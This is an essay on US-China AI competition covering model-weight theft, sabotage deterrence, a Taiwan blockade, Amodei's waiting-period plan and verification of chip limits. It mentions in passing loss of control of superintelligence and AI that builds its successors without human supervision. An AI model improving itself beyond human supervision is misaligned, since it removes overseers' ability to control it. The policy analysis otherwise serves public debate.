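In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain, whose security can stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a determined state. A government would choose theft only if the model were much better than anything it could soon build or distil. That is rarely true of public models, which open-weight models soon match. Unreleased models are more tempting because outsiders cannot distil them. The thief also needs enough chips to run many copies.

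In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, China gains by waiting to steal a better model. They estimate that stealing Agent-1 would have made Chinese research nearly 50% faster, a much smaller gain than Agent-2 brings. But a real government could not know how good the next model would be or whether its spies could still steal it.

A president would need to be confident about who the thief was before retaliating with cyberattacks, and would need a target that they could damage. In the scenario, China's development zone is a poor target because it is isolated. OpenBrain can't cut itself off as completely, because its data centres must exchange weights quickly during training. American labs also serve the public over the internet, so they might lose more than a closed Chinese site would if both countries launched cyberattacks.

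Moving forces around Taiwan is the easiest of these steps to imagine, since it takes little effort and can be reversed. It makes sense if each government expects the other to see the move as a warning rather than as preparation for war, but in a security dilemma that expectation may be wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from trying to dominate the world through AI. Rivals would disable any such project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

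The idea suits a country that is behind, since China would not need as much compute as OpenAI to damage OpenAI's data centres. Harithas's comparison with nuclear arsenals therefore works better here than it did for matching compute.

Deterrence works only if each state can detect a dangerous project in time, credibly threaten to stop it, and tell rivals what would provoke an attack.

Detection is difficult because satellite images can show a new data centre but not what its chips are calculating, and a breakthrough might come from a better method tested in an existing building. Defenders of the idea can reply that a bid for dominance would occupy many chips and people for months, giving spies time to notice. This argument is more convincing for American companies than for a closed site in China.

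Setting a known threshold may be harder still. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually, and the same cluster can both serve customers and run experiments. Governments could announce that they will not tolerate AI that builds its successors without human supervision, but a rival would need to see inside a lab to know whether the lab had crossed that line.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat itself is dangerous, because an attack could start a war. Sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it. If labs learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them. The paper nevertheless considers deterrence promising, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent. Under mutual deterrence, both sides slow down instead of speeding up as they would in a race. A temporary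 delay can therefore be valuable, provided governments use it to negotiate or make AI safer.

### One large site or many small ones?

A concentrated build-up affects how easily a rival can find and attack the project. The 700,000 H100-equivalents in the 18-month schedule above would need about 1.3 gigawatts, and a single campus of that size would be impossible to hide from satellites. If the chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, each site would need about 13 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. Losing one site would then remove 1% of the project's compute.

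Dispersing the chips has drawbacks, however. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model across 100 distant sites, and each site would need its own guards. The project would also depend on links that a rival might tap or cut. A single site is easier to guard and to disconnect from outside networks, so concentrating the chips protects them better against spies and hackers but exposes them more to missiles.

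If Beijing wanted to reassure Washington, it might prefer a few large sites, because the United States could count them and would know it could strike them. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, although it has begun production in Arizona. Nvidia is expected to ship an average of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month in 2026. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped most of these shipments, Nvidia's customers, who are mostly American, could lose more compute in a month than Chinese chipmakers produce in a year.

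A blockade would reduce China's chip supply too. Smuggled and licensed chips provided about 640,000 of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents China added at home in 2026, or 37%. A blockade would probably also bring sanctions on the foreign memory and equipment that Chinese chip factories need.

A blockade would stop new deliveries but leave existing chips running. If the American total stayed at the 35 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026, and China added 0.7 million a year to its 3.7 million, China would need about 45 years to catch up. Even if it pooled every chip in the country, it would take nearly five years to match OpenAI's projected 7 million. Washington could also give OpenAI chips that belong to other American companies.

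A blockade would benefit Beijing mainly by stopping American labs from quadrupling their compute every year. That could matter if a decisive advantage depended on chips that TSMC had not yet delivered. If the leader could gain that advantage with chips it already had, the blockade would come too late and would give Washington a reason to use its advantage.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so chips are more likely to influence the timing of an attack than to be its only cause. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked the United States to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

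### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint because the same power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race more likely to end in war or loss of control. They also warn that a government that won the race and kept control of its AI might become too powerful for its own citizens to restrain. If superintelligence would not be that powerful, there is less reason to race for it.

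This is a good argument against an all-out race for superintelligence, but it is weaker against ordinary competition. Better AI could give a country a large advantage in cybersecurity or manufacturing without letting it defeat every rival. Much of China's current policy aims at such benefits, so Beijing could accept the argument and still want more chips.

### Amodei's plan and China

The most prominent proposal for slowing down came from Anthropic's chief executive on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It sets out principles for laws on frontier AI, summarised in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Under these principles, labs would assess a model's risks from the start of training, and outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. A government agency could block a training run if a model's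 capabilities got ahead of its safeguards.

The plan also includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he combined his call for a slowdown with measures to restrict China's AI development. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported that critics called these measures hostile and groundless. In this plan, the restrictions support the slowdown, because the United States can slow down alone only until it has used up its lead, and chip controls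 may lengthen that lead.

Waiting periods probably cannot lengthen the race enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because a lab can continue its research during the wait with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

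If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, a four-month delay would use up between half and all of the American lead, which was four to eight months on public tests in 2026. Doubling the compute gap adds about three months to the lead, by the rough formula used earlier, so strict controls might make up for most of a 60-day wait. But in September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and even one extra year would require a compute gap 13.5 times as large by the same formula. A delay may use up less of the lead than calculated above, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat too.

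Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches a similar conclusion for the AI Futures Project. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If talks failed and China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

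An American pause might have the opposite effect, because the follower in Roussel and colleagues' model can gain by racing while the leader waits. Leavy (2026) objected to Amodei's September proposal for much the same reason in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Beijing might well see a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as a way to keep China behind.

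Others doubt that Anthropic will slow down much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models came before the danger point, the waits would total only 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September that Anthropic wanted to help write the rules of a race it was winning.

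Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal met a cold reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI was at least a partial exception. Within hours of Amodei's essay, its leaders called for shared limits on AI capabilities and revealed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. But according to Parekh, they did not propose government enforcement.

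### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments agreed in May to resume talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little.

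In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up the alert channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

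Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

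Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then said the limit applied to "major military actions", which is much narrower. Xinhua's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not a military agreement. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

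These talks could prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, but so far they leave out both chip controls and the pace of development, which matter most to the race.

### What each side would need to verify

Before slowing down, Washington would want to know where China's chips are and whether a hidden project is using them. Beijing would want evidence that every leading American lab is obeying the limit, including with unreleased models. It would also want credible assurance that Washington will not use the delay to tighten chip controls.

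| What to verify | What outsiders can already see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips | Large sites, power lines, some trade records | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| The size of a training run | Very little | A run that uses a small part of a cluster |
| Waiting periods before AI helps with research | Companies' own statements | Almost all use inside a lab |
| Limits on capabilities | Tests of released models | Unreleased models |

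Counting chips would not be enough. The low and high estimates of how many chips smugglers brought into China through 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. A hidden project with a tenth of that number could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a quarter of that compute. China would find it even harder to check American labs, because 1% of the projected American compute could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days.

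Inspectors would therefore need access to the labs, or at least to reliable records of how the labs use their chips. The evaluators Amodei proposes could check this for an American regulator, but neither government is likely to let its rival's inspectors near its best models. Independent inspectors might be more acceptable if they could confirm that a lab had followed the rules without revealing how its models work.

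Amodei now prefers limits on capabilities to caps on compute, because capability limits reward labs for making models safer. But in an agreement with China, compute caps would be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without testing a secret model. Beijing could start by sharing part of its register of the country's computing resources, and Washington could offer a matching list of large American sites. These lists would not reveal every training run, but they would make either government less likely to mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret national project.
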